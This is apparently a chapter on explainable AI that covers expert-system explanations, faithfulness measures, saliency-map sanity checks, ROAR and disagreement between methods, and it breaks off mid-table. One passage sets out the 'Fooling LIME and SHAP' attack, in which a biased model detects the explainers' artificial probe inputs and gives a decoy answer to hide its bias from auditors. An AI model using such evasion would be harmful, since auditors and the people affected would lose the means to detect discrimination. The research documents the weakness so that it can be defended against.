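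MYCIN produced these answers from a record of the consultation, arranged as a tree. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. MYCIN generated the English from templates for the 60 building blocks of its rules, so a new rule made of the same blocks needed no text of its own. This design almost guaranteed that the answers were faithful, because they restated the rules MYCIN had applied.

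However, each answer covered only part of the reasoning. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that a doctor who wanted all of it had to ask for every rule. Doctors could add a number to WHY to get several rules at once, but they seldom did. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, add that a long chain of rules rarely reads as a coherent argument.

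The rules also left out the reasons behind them. For one serious bacterial infection, MYCIN recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug. The two drugs reinforce each other, which an expert would know but a student might not. The rule did not include this fact, and MYCIN could reach the right recommendation without it.

To shorten the chains, Wallis and Shortliffe gave each concept one score for complexity and another for importance. Their prototype then left out steps that a particular reader would find too obvious or too technical. One chain runs from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones through six intermediate steps, including the breakdown of bone and a rise in blood calcium. A user who rated their own expertise at 3 out of 10 was told only that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the prototype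 restored the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

The short version is still true, because it skips links in the chain without changing any. It is harder to shorten an explanation of our bank's network and keep it true, because an omitted feature may have changed the result.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the rules

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) addressed expert systems' inability to give reasons for their advice. The test case was an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered. Some questions were about the program's methods or the meaning of its terms. Others were about the justification for its advice, such as why it recommended reducing the dose temporarily,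 and the program could not answer these.

Its explanations were translations of its own code. For a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, it reported adding myxedema to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The explanation was accurate, but most of it described record-keeping, and it never plainly stated that the program was reducing the dose. The program also couldn't explain the medical reason for the reduction, because its code didn't contain it. The programmers had used that knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it.

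Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. It started with causal facts, for instance that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that adds to its dangers. XPLAIN combined these into specific instructions, including one to reduce the dose when potassium is low. A doctor who asked why the dosing program needed a potassium reading received the goal, the causal facts and the instruction. XPLAIN also marked the record-keeping steps so that explanations for doctors could omit them.

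These explanations were faithful in a slightly different sense from MYCIN's. The finished program only checked the potassium and adjusted the dose, while the physiology explained how that instruction came to be in the program. The equivalent for a bank would be a note that its analysts had included missed payments because people who miss them default more often. An applicant might well want to know this, but no such note exists for a neural network whose weights were set by training.

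Swartout supported the method with sample explanations but did not test whether doctors understood them better. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, thought the explanations excellent but best suited to the engineers who build such systems. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, report that developers were slow to adopt a later framework by Swartout's group. The framework required developers to write down abstract knowledge that the system did not need to solve problems.

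### Rebuilding the reasoning for the reader

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson argue that existing explanations suited engineers far better than users because they were little more than traces of the system's steps. Their prototype, REX, separated the explanation from the reasoning by using a second program to construct the explanation. As Lacave and Díez describe it, the expert system supplied clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected some of them. The second program then searched its own store of knowledge for concepts that would justify those clues and put the result into English.

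Wick distinguishes the "line of reasoning" the system followed from the "line of explanation" the user receives, and accepts that they may differ. If the system's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can present one that is easier to understand. Wick based this on human experts, who do not remember every step they took and fill the gaps from other sources, such as textbooks. He suggests this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations good, but it also lets people give sincere and convincing accounts that are wrong.

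If REX explained our bank's refusals, it might take the low income and the missed payment as clues, then add that people who miss payments often have debts elsewhere. This could be true of borrowers and help the applicant make sense of the refusal, even if other debts had no effect on the model's output. The more clues the explanation must fit, the less REX can add in this way. LIME also replaces the model's method with a simpler one, but it at least measures the gap between the two.

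Barzilay and colleagues object that REX has to repeat much of the expert system's work. In 1998 they proposed a compromise in which the expert system fills in a second, simpler description of the problem as it reasons. They built such a description for a program that advises software engineers on security. The program's own rules relate a defence to its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and the damage that would negate the defence. The explanation includes only the defence and the damage it prevents. This is much easier to read and comes from the actual reasoning, but engineers who do not learn what could negate a defence may rely on that defence too much.

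None of these methods became standard. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that most expert systems of the day had a poorer explanation capability than MYCIN.

### Fidelity first

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) drew up nine requirements from studies of how people explain things and from their own experience building systems. The first, fidelity, is that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if people are to trust it. They rule out text that a programmer writes in advance, because the program may change while the text stays the same. The bank's letter about "too many accounts open" would not meet the fidelity requirement.

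Four of the other requirements concern the reader:

- **Naturalness:** explanations should be coherent and follow the patterns of human conversation.
- **Responsiveness:** the system should answer follow-up questions.
- **Flexibility:** it should have more than one way of explaining the same thing.
- **Sensitivity:** it should take account of the user's knowledge and goals, and of what it has already told them.

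The remaining four criteria mostly concern the people who build the system. The system should draw on several kinds of knowledge, accept new types of question, transfer to other subjects and learn from experience.

Swartout and Moore's shorter list from 1993 consists of fidelity, understandability, enough knowledge to answer users' questions, low construction overhead and efficiency. Construction overhead belongs on the list, given how developers had reacted to the earlier framework.

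Neither list includes a way to measure fidelity or a rule for balancing it against the other requirements. Moore and Paris hoped to avoid this tradeoff by planning each explanation directly from the knowledge the system used to solve the problem. This was reasonable for a system whose knowledge people had written down.

### Rules extracted from neural networks

A neural network has no such rules to recite. In the 1990s, researchers developed algorithms that extracted rules from trained networks, producing what XAI researchers now call surrogate models. A 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle judged the extracted rules by four qualities:

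- **Accuracy:** they classify new cases correctly.
- **Fidelity:** they reproduce the network's outputs.
- **Consistency:** they classify new cases in the same way when the network is trained again.
- **Comprehensibility:** there are few rules, with few conditions in each.

The survey also compared the algorithms themselves, for example by how much computation they needed and how far they looked inside the network.

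Accuracy and fidelity do not always rise together. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 loans and the extracted rules agree with it on 90. The rules may be right about anywhere from 70 to 90 loans, depending on which is right about the 10 where they disagree. When the rules correct one of the network's mistakes, they gain accuracy but lose fidelity.

The meaning of fidelity had also changed. For Moore and Paris, a faithful explanation reflects the system's reasoning, whereas in rule extraction it only has to give the same outputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces a general formula for the newer meaning back to Craven and Shavlik (1995), who averaged the disagreement between explanation and model over many inputs. Matching outputs is much easier to measure, but even the postcode surrogate could score well on it.

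### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper also proposed three levels at which to test interpretability.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task | Loan officers use explanations to find mistaken refusals |
| Human-grounded | People who need no special expertise | A simplified task | Volunteers use explanations to predict the model's output for invented applicants |
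| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A proxy measure | Software counts the features in each explanation |

Tests further down the table are cheaper but provide less evidence about real use. A proxy is most convincing when experiments with people have already shown that it tracks something they need.

### From four principles to twelve properties, and back to four

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs. The explanation should be meaningful to its intended recipients, and it should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

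The first principle requires an explanation but sets no standard for it, and the last concerns the system's use more than its explanations. The other two correspond to comprehensibility to the reader and faithfulness to the model. NIST acknowledges that a detailed explanation may be accurate but inaccessible to some audiences.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) uses a much finer division into twelve properties, whose names all begin with "Co".

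| Property | What it describes | Model or reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Model |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Model |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Both |
| Contrastivity | Whether it separates this output from other possible ones | Both |
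| Covariate complexity | How complicated its features and their interactions are | Reader |
| Compactness | How long it is | Reader |
| Composition | How it is organised and presented | Reader |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about probability | Both |
| Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs | Reader |
| Coherence | How well it agrees with what people already know or believe | Reader |
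| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or adjust it | Reader |

Correctness is what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and coherence is close to what they call plausibility. An explanation can therefore do well on most of this list and still misdescribe the model. The bank's invented letter, for example, is compact, well organised and coherent, and it is also consistent if every applicant with twelve accounts receives it.

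Subhash and colleagues reduced the twelve properties to four by comparing their mathematical definitions. They surveyed five years of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, then followed the citations and searched for the terms they found. They discovered that researchers used different names for the same quantity and the same name for different ones. For instance, what one paper called robustness was stability in another and fidelity in a third. Almost all the definitions fell into four groups:

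- **Faithfulness:** how well the explanation captures the way the model makes its decisions.
- **Complexity:** how much mental effort the explanation demands.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Homogeneity:** whether a property, usually faithfulness, is equally good for different groups of people.

Subhash and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean instability, which is usually a fault. This is almost unrelated to Moore and Paris's requirement of the same name, which was that explanations adapt to the user. The four groups also cover only properties that have formulas, so they have no obvious place for an explanation's context or controllability.

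Some of the formulas are doubtful measures of the properties they are named after. One measure of complexity is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution. An explanation that divides the attribution equally between two features has an entropy of 0.69. One that gives 90% to a single feature and spreads the rest evenly over 22 others has an entropy of 0.63, so it counts as simpler even though it lists 23 features. Subhash and colleagues themselves warn that the measure may not match how people think of complexity.

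Homogeneity is a useful addition because an average can hide a badly served group. Suppose a bank's explanations match its model for 95% of 800 salaried applicants and 75% of 200 self-employed ones. The overall figure is 91%, which is 16 points higher than the figure for the self-employed. But the bank could close the gap by giving salaried applicants less faithful explanations, so homogeneity is of little use without a minimum standard of faithfulness.

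The right balance also depends on the explanation's purpose. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The applicant's explanation must not include irrelevant features, because acting on any feature it lists should change the output. The scientist can use expertise to discard irrelevant features, and may worry more about missing a relevant one and be willing to read a much longer explanation.

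### Criteria that conflict

Some measures handle the trade-off between faithfulness and complexity by fixing one and optimising the other. Effective complexity, for example, is the smallest number of features that keeps the error below a chosen limit. This at least makes the trade-off explicit, since a bank that wants its letters to cite only three features has to state how much error it accepts.

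Faithfulness can also conflict with stability. Telling every refused applicant that their income was too low would be perfectly stable, but unfaithful whenever the model had refused them for another reason. Smoothing, a more realistic method, averages the explanations of many similar inputs. Subhash and colleagues cite one study in which smoothing made explanations much less faithful, and another that proved it can make them more faithful under certain assumptions. The conflict is therefore not inevitable, but a faithful explanation sometimes has to change sharply between similar inputs. In Chen and colleagues' points table, for example, the penalty drops sharply when the external risk estimate rises from 63 to 64, so the explanation should change too.

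The conflict with plausibility, which led Jacovi and Goldberg to oppose scoring explanations against human reasons, is easier to overlook. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that this scoring seems to work as long as the model is sensible. Faithful explanations score poorly when the model has learned something strange, which is when an engineer most needs them.

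Wang and Wang demonstrated this with the Pointing Game, a common test of whether the most important pixel in an explanation lies on the object in the picture. They used a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits, because its weights show exactly how it works. They then changed the weights so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. The model gave the same answers as before, so its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the most important pixel was now always the one in the corner, and the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to zero, although the explanations were faithful in both cases.

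The experiment is a good argument against the Pointing Game as a test of faithfulness, because the test compares explanations only with the picture and not with the model. The argument holds even though one could object that the corner pixel made no difference to which digit the model chose. Explaining why it chose a 7 rather than a 1 would have meant subtracting the two scores, which would have removed the corner pixel from the explanation.

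### What researchers test in practice

Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an XAI method at major AI and machine-learning conferences over seven years. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing. One in five tested the method with users. Hand-picked examples mainly show that an explanation can be plausible, but they don't show how often it is wrong.

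Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a far lower figure, 0.7%. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested testing with people. Three people read and scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 (54%) reported a study with people. The 0.7% is those 128 papers as a share of the original 18,254.

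The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. To be among the 253, a paper needed a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 40 participants" would count as having no human test unless it also used a listed phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But if Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five held for all these papers, the error would be nearly thirtyfold.

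The two reviews also included different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, while the Scopus search could pick up any paper that mentioned explainable AI in its abstract, including one that applied SHAP to hospital records. Researchers who only apply an existing method have less reason to run a user study. Suh and colleagues left out workshop papers, reviews and papers in other languages.

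They also cite two smaller counts. Tim Miller and colleagues looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, and Wells and Bednarz looked at 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

| Review | Papers | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from one workshop | None |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 8 (32%) |
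| Nauta and colleagues | More than 300 that introduced a method | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mentioned explainable AI | At least 128 (0.7%) |

The four samples are too different to average, and the smaller ones leave a lot of uncertainty. But in all four, most papers appear to include no test of anyone's understanding. Nauta and colleagues' figure is probably the best guide for papers that propose a new method.

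Some human studies are also poorly designed. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for people such as doctors or pilots. Some measured plausibility at best, because they only asked participants whether they found the method explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one containing grammatical errors.

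Researchers who skipped human tests often treated comprehensibility as obvious. Some argued that their method was explainable by design, and others that its explanations were short or in ordinary language. Some compared their explanations with ones that people had written, which tests whether the two are similar but not whether people understand them. Knowing about the problem does not seem to help much. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues' complaint about the lack of human testing, and five of those included none.

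## Experiments that test explanations against the model

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by checking it against the model, without asking any readers. But they have no correct explanation to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate them. Each test therefore checks something that should be true if the explanation is faithful, for instance that deleting the words it names will change the output. An explanation can pass one test and fail another, and some tests have turned out to be faulty.

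### Three formulas and a two-word example

Suppose a film-review classifier gives a 0.95 probability that a review is positive if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and 0.5 otherwise. One review contains both words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two scores for a rationale, which is an explanation that singles out part of the input. Here x is the input, r is the rationale, x∖r is the input without the rationale, and f(x) is the model's probability for its original answer.

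- **Sufficiency** = f(x) − f(r). This is how far the probability falls when the model sees only the rationale, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** = f(x) − f(x∖r). This is how far it falls when somebody deletes the rationale, so higher is better.

The rationale "excellent" gets a perfect 0 on sufficiency, because that word alone produces a probability of 0.95. It also gets 0 on comprehensiveness, the worst possible score here, because "superb" keeps the probability at 0.95 when "excellent" is removed.

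| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0 | 0 |
| "excellent" and "superb" | 0 | 0.45 |
| "the" | 0.45 | 0 |
| The whole review | 0 | 0.45 |

Copying out the whole review gets the best possible marks on both, so the scores are useful only for comparing rationales of similar length.

For feature attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity:

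INFD = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

I is a change to the input, φ is the attribution, and E is the average over the changes the researcher has chosen. For each change, φ·I is the drop in output predicted by the attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

Which attribution has the lowest infidelity depends on the changes a researcher tests. If a researcher removes one word at a time from our review, the probability never moves, and the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives both words zero. If the attributions must also add up to 0.45, the drop in probability when both words are removed, the best attribution gives each word 0.225, its Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the best explanation is the plain derivative for tiny changes to single features, the effect of each removal when whole features are removed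 one at a time, and the Shapley value for a particular weighting of groups of features. So researchers cannot use infidelity to determine which of these methods is most faithful until they decide which changes are relevant.

DeYoung and colleagues used their own scores to compare three ways of ranking the words in film reviews. Deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.19, averaged over deletions ranging from the top 1% of words to the top half. The drop was 0.14 for derivatives, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for words chosen at random. Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence, so the most plausible of the three methods was the least faithful by this measure. On a harder task, inferring the results of medical trials, the classifier was weak and LIME scored barely higher (0.006) than random words (−0.001). DeYoung's group did not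 claim that these were the best measures, and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" more in the sense of probabilistic sufficient explanations. If a bank explained a refusal by "income below £35,000", they would measure how often the model refuses other applicants with incomes that low. DeYoung's score instead requires the model's output for an application with every other entry missing. Using real applicants avoids such artificial inputs, but a detailed explanation may fit too few applicants to give a reliable figure.

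### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output until all the weights were random. At each stage, they compared the map with the original.

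Scrambling the network substantially changed the maps of plain derivatives and those from GradCAM, a method that builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the derivative that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for the scrambled network as for the trained one. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way.

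In a second experiment, they trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, even though the network had not learned to recognise zeros.

Nobody would have noticed this by looking at the maps. The ones that failed looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any network. The result for Integrated Gradients was less clear. A bird's outline remained visible in its maps after several stages of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately, so whether the method passed depends on whether the user looks at the signs.

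The test can only rule methods out, because a program that converted a network's weights into meaningless speckles would pass it. Researchers still use it as a minimum check, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a new kind of image classifier.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also design a task for which they know what a good explanation should show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks trained on images of two objects, such as a handwritten digit and a shape. One network had to name the digit and another the shape, so a faithful map should highlight a different object for each network.

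Plain derivatives and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. On these images, the scrambling test gives no reason to prefer either method. The test's result therefore depends on the data as well as the method, which corrects Adebayo's group. A likely reason is that an ordinary test picture contains a single object, so a map that mostly traces edges will fall on that object whether or not the network has learned anything.

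Planted answers also have a weakness. The researcher plants them in the data, but the network may predict the label from something else. In an extreme example, Wang and Wang altered photographs in ways that people cannot see until an untrained network classified 99.96% of them correctly. The objects were still visible, but the network had never learned to recognise them, so a map that highlighted them would have been misleading.

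### Deleting pixels and retraining

An older test called pixel flipping deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the network's performance falls. When Wang and Wang ran it on a standard image network, deleting pixels at random reduced performance more than deleting the ones GradCAM ranked highest. Taken at face value, this would mean that a random ranking explains the network better than GradCAM does.

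Hooker and colleagues had already pointed out that a photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may fail because the picture is unfamiliar and not because it has lost important information. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, a network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 64%, which showed that most of the information was still there.

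Hooker's group therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the pixels that an explanation method rates as important from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how much accuracy falls. A good method should cause a large fall. The group made 540 altered versions of three image collections and trained five networks on each.

Derivatives, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than deleting pixels at random, at every level of deletion from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, was no better. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

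Later experiments partly confirmed these results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels selected using Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor score for Integrated Gradients, even though that method's attributions add up correctly to the output.

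However, a high ROAR score may reflect the shape of a map more than its accuracy. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. The scores often improved anyway, and blurrier maps tended to score higher on all three image collections they tested. Deleting a whole patch removes much more information than deleting scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Hooker's group had noticed that their two successful methods tended to delete whole objects. This may explain part of those methods' success, and it makes the poor results of the other methods harder to interpret.

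A second objection is that ROAR never tests the original model on the data with features removed. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to a particular network. If a bank's model relied on postcode, but a retrained model could get the same information from income, the retrained model would stay accurate and ROAR would count postcode as unimportant.

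Hooker's own demonstration on artificial data has this problem. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the team tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the team removed these features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they started removing the informative features, and they took this as the correct result.

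But all 16 features also contained a shared source of noise. Suppose one instrument records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. The second recording contains no information about the signal by itself, but the best model subtracts it from the first. The fitted model likewise relied on the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel the noise in the other four. After retraining, the model could cancel the noise using only the four remaining features. The ranking was therefore wrong about which features were informative, as intended, but much less wrong about which ones the original model relied on.

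### Models built to mislead

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues put the known answer into the model instead of the data. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Many of the altered cases that these methods submit to a model look unlike any real one, and the company can exploit this with a model e that has three parts:

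e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The biased model f used only race, except for loans, where it used only gender. The harmless model ψ used an irrelevant decoy feature. A third model, trained to tell real cases from altered ones, selected which of the two to use. The table gives results for versions with one decoy. A method counts as misled about a case if its explanation ranked the decoy above the feature that the biased model used.

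| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with the biased model on real cases (LIME version, SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 100%, 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 100%, 75% |
| 1,000 German borrowers | 91% | 85% | 100%, 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the decoy's weight went from 0 to 0.42. But race alone still determined the output for every real defendant in the test.

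The results for SHAP are less damning than they look. SHAP did worst on the communities, where the disguised model gave a different answer from the biased one in a quarter of real cases. The decoy had determined the output in those cases, so SHAP was correct not to attribute the output to race. SHAP also did better against two decoys, which displaced race as the top-ranked feature for only about 70% of defendants and communities.

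An attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so a regulator who used both might notice a discrepancy. A simpler check, comparing the models' outputs for different groups, would also have revealed the bias without any explanation, because the models treated real people according to race or gender. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on LIME or SHAP to certify a model whose owner has a reason to cheat. Researchers are working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but the weakness applies to any method that judges a model by its response to unrealistic inputs, including some of the faithfulness measures above.

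### When methods disagree

Developers who have no intention of deceiving anyone still have to choose between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but accepted different numbers because methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

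Krishna's group then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts only features that are also in the same position. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs of methods. For a network trained on seven facts about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was somewhat higher on these data, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because any two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three.

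On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

In an online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same output and said which they would rely on. When the two disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the times it appeared and derivatives multiplied by the input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

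Krishna's group also report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five did not know what to do, and two proposed measuring fidelity.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. Suppose a model scores risk as 2 points for each £1,000 of debt plus 5 for each credit card, and an applicant has £20,000 of debt and two cards. The derivatives are 2 and 5, which puts cards first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 40 and 10, which puts debt first. Both results are exactly right, since the first describes the effect of a small change in each feature and the second describes what each feature contributed to the score. Wang and Wang make the same point about linear models. Krishna's group found that these two methods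 consistently disagreed on the data about defendants but agreed better on the news articles.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Developers would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also alters the model to make the explanations agree, so developers would have to check what else had changed.

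### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

When explanation methods disagree, measuring their faithfulness may not settle which is best, because the measures disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight of these measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. It sorts the eight into three families.

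| Family | Measures | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation | Its numbers predict or track changes in the model's score |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness; pixel flipping; prediction gap on important features | Disturbing the features it names changes the score |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency; insertion; prediction gap on unimportant features | The features it names support the output by themselves, or disturbing the others makes no difference |

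They built a model to prove that the families can conflict. It gives a score of 20 to an input with four features, and removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then compared three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
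|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores better on one measure. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 gives the exact drop in the model's output when any one feature is removed, so its infidelity is zero. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19 points, although removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1, because each can largely substitute for the other, like "excellent" and "superb". The model is invented, so the example shows that rankings can reverse between measures, but not how often they do.

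Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts are not mainly measurement errors. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge whether a statement is accurate without knowing what it means. Highlighting "excellent" in our review could mean that the word was enough for a positive answer, which is what sufficiency tests, and this is true. It could also mean that the answer depended on the word, which is what comprehensiveness tests, and this is false because "superb" would have produced the same answer. On this view, it isn't enough to require that an explanation be faithful. Someone must also specify what the explanation means, based on how people will use it. Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to a US bank's procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters.

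Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly argued that what people read into an explanation matters. Shanklin adds an account of where the different readings appear in existing formulas, so a developer can see what a score of 0.45 measures.

### Whether some measures are simply worse

Many measures may instead conflict because some of them are bad. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) supports this view, using techniques that psychologists use to check whether a test gives stable results. As *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains, several explanation methods are scored on each image, and a reliable measure should rank them in much the same order on every image. The measures in the 2019 study were unreliable for the network it examined. A difference in claims cannot explain this result, because the claim stays the same from one image to the next. The best method could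 vary between images, but then an average score would be a poor guide to any single explanation. Shanklin and colleagues themselves quote a 2025 study which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Shanklin's group accept that measurement errors occur, but argue that a reliable measure may still test the wrong claim. This is correct, but it doesn't show that most disagreement in practice comes from measures testing different claims. Their evidence is the formulas of eight measures, chosen partly for variety, and they did not count how often each kind of disagreement arises. Their framework also covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it leaves out ROAR.

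The two positions are compatible, and pixel flipping shows why both are needed. It is arguably an accurate test of whether blanking out the pixels a map highlights will lower the score, and by that standard the random map did beat GradCAM. But hardly anyone looks at a saliency map to learn how the network would respond to a mostly blank picture, and pixel flipping is a bad test of whether the network used those pixels to recognise the object. Developers therefore have to state the claim first, then check the measure on models where they know whether the claim is true, such as the two-word classifier or the ones that Slack's group built.

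Some explanations are unfaithful whichever measure from the list is used. Naming "the" as the explanation in our review example gets the worst possible score on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The bank's letter about "too many accounts open" would do no better, because the accounts played no part in the refusal.

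## Experiments that test explanations on people

Checking an explanation against the model does not show how people will interpret it. A loan officer might draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly faithful explanation, or find an invented one very helpful. Only a minority of XAI papers report tests with people, and those tests measure different things.

### What a study can measure

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Example for a bank |
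|---|---|---|
| Liking | They ask people to rate the explanation | Applicants rate the clarity of a refusal letter |
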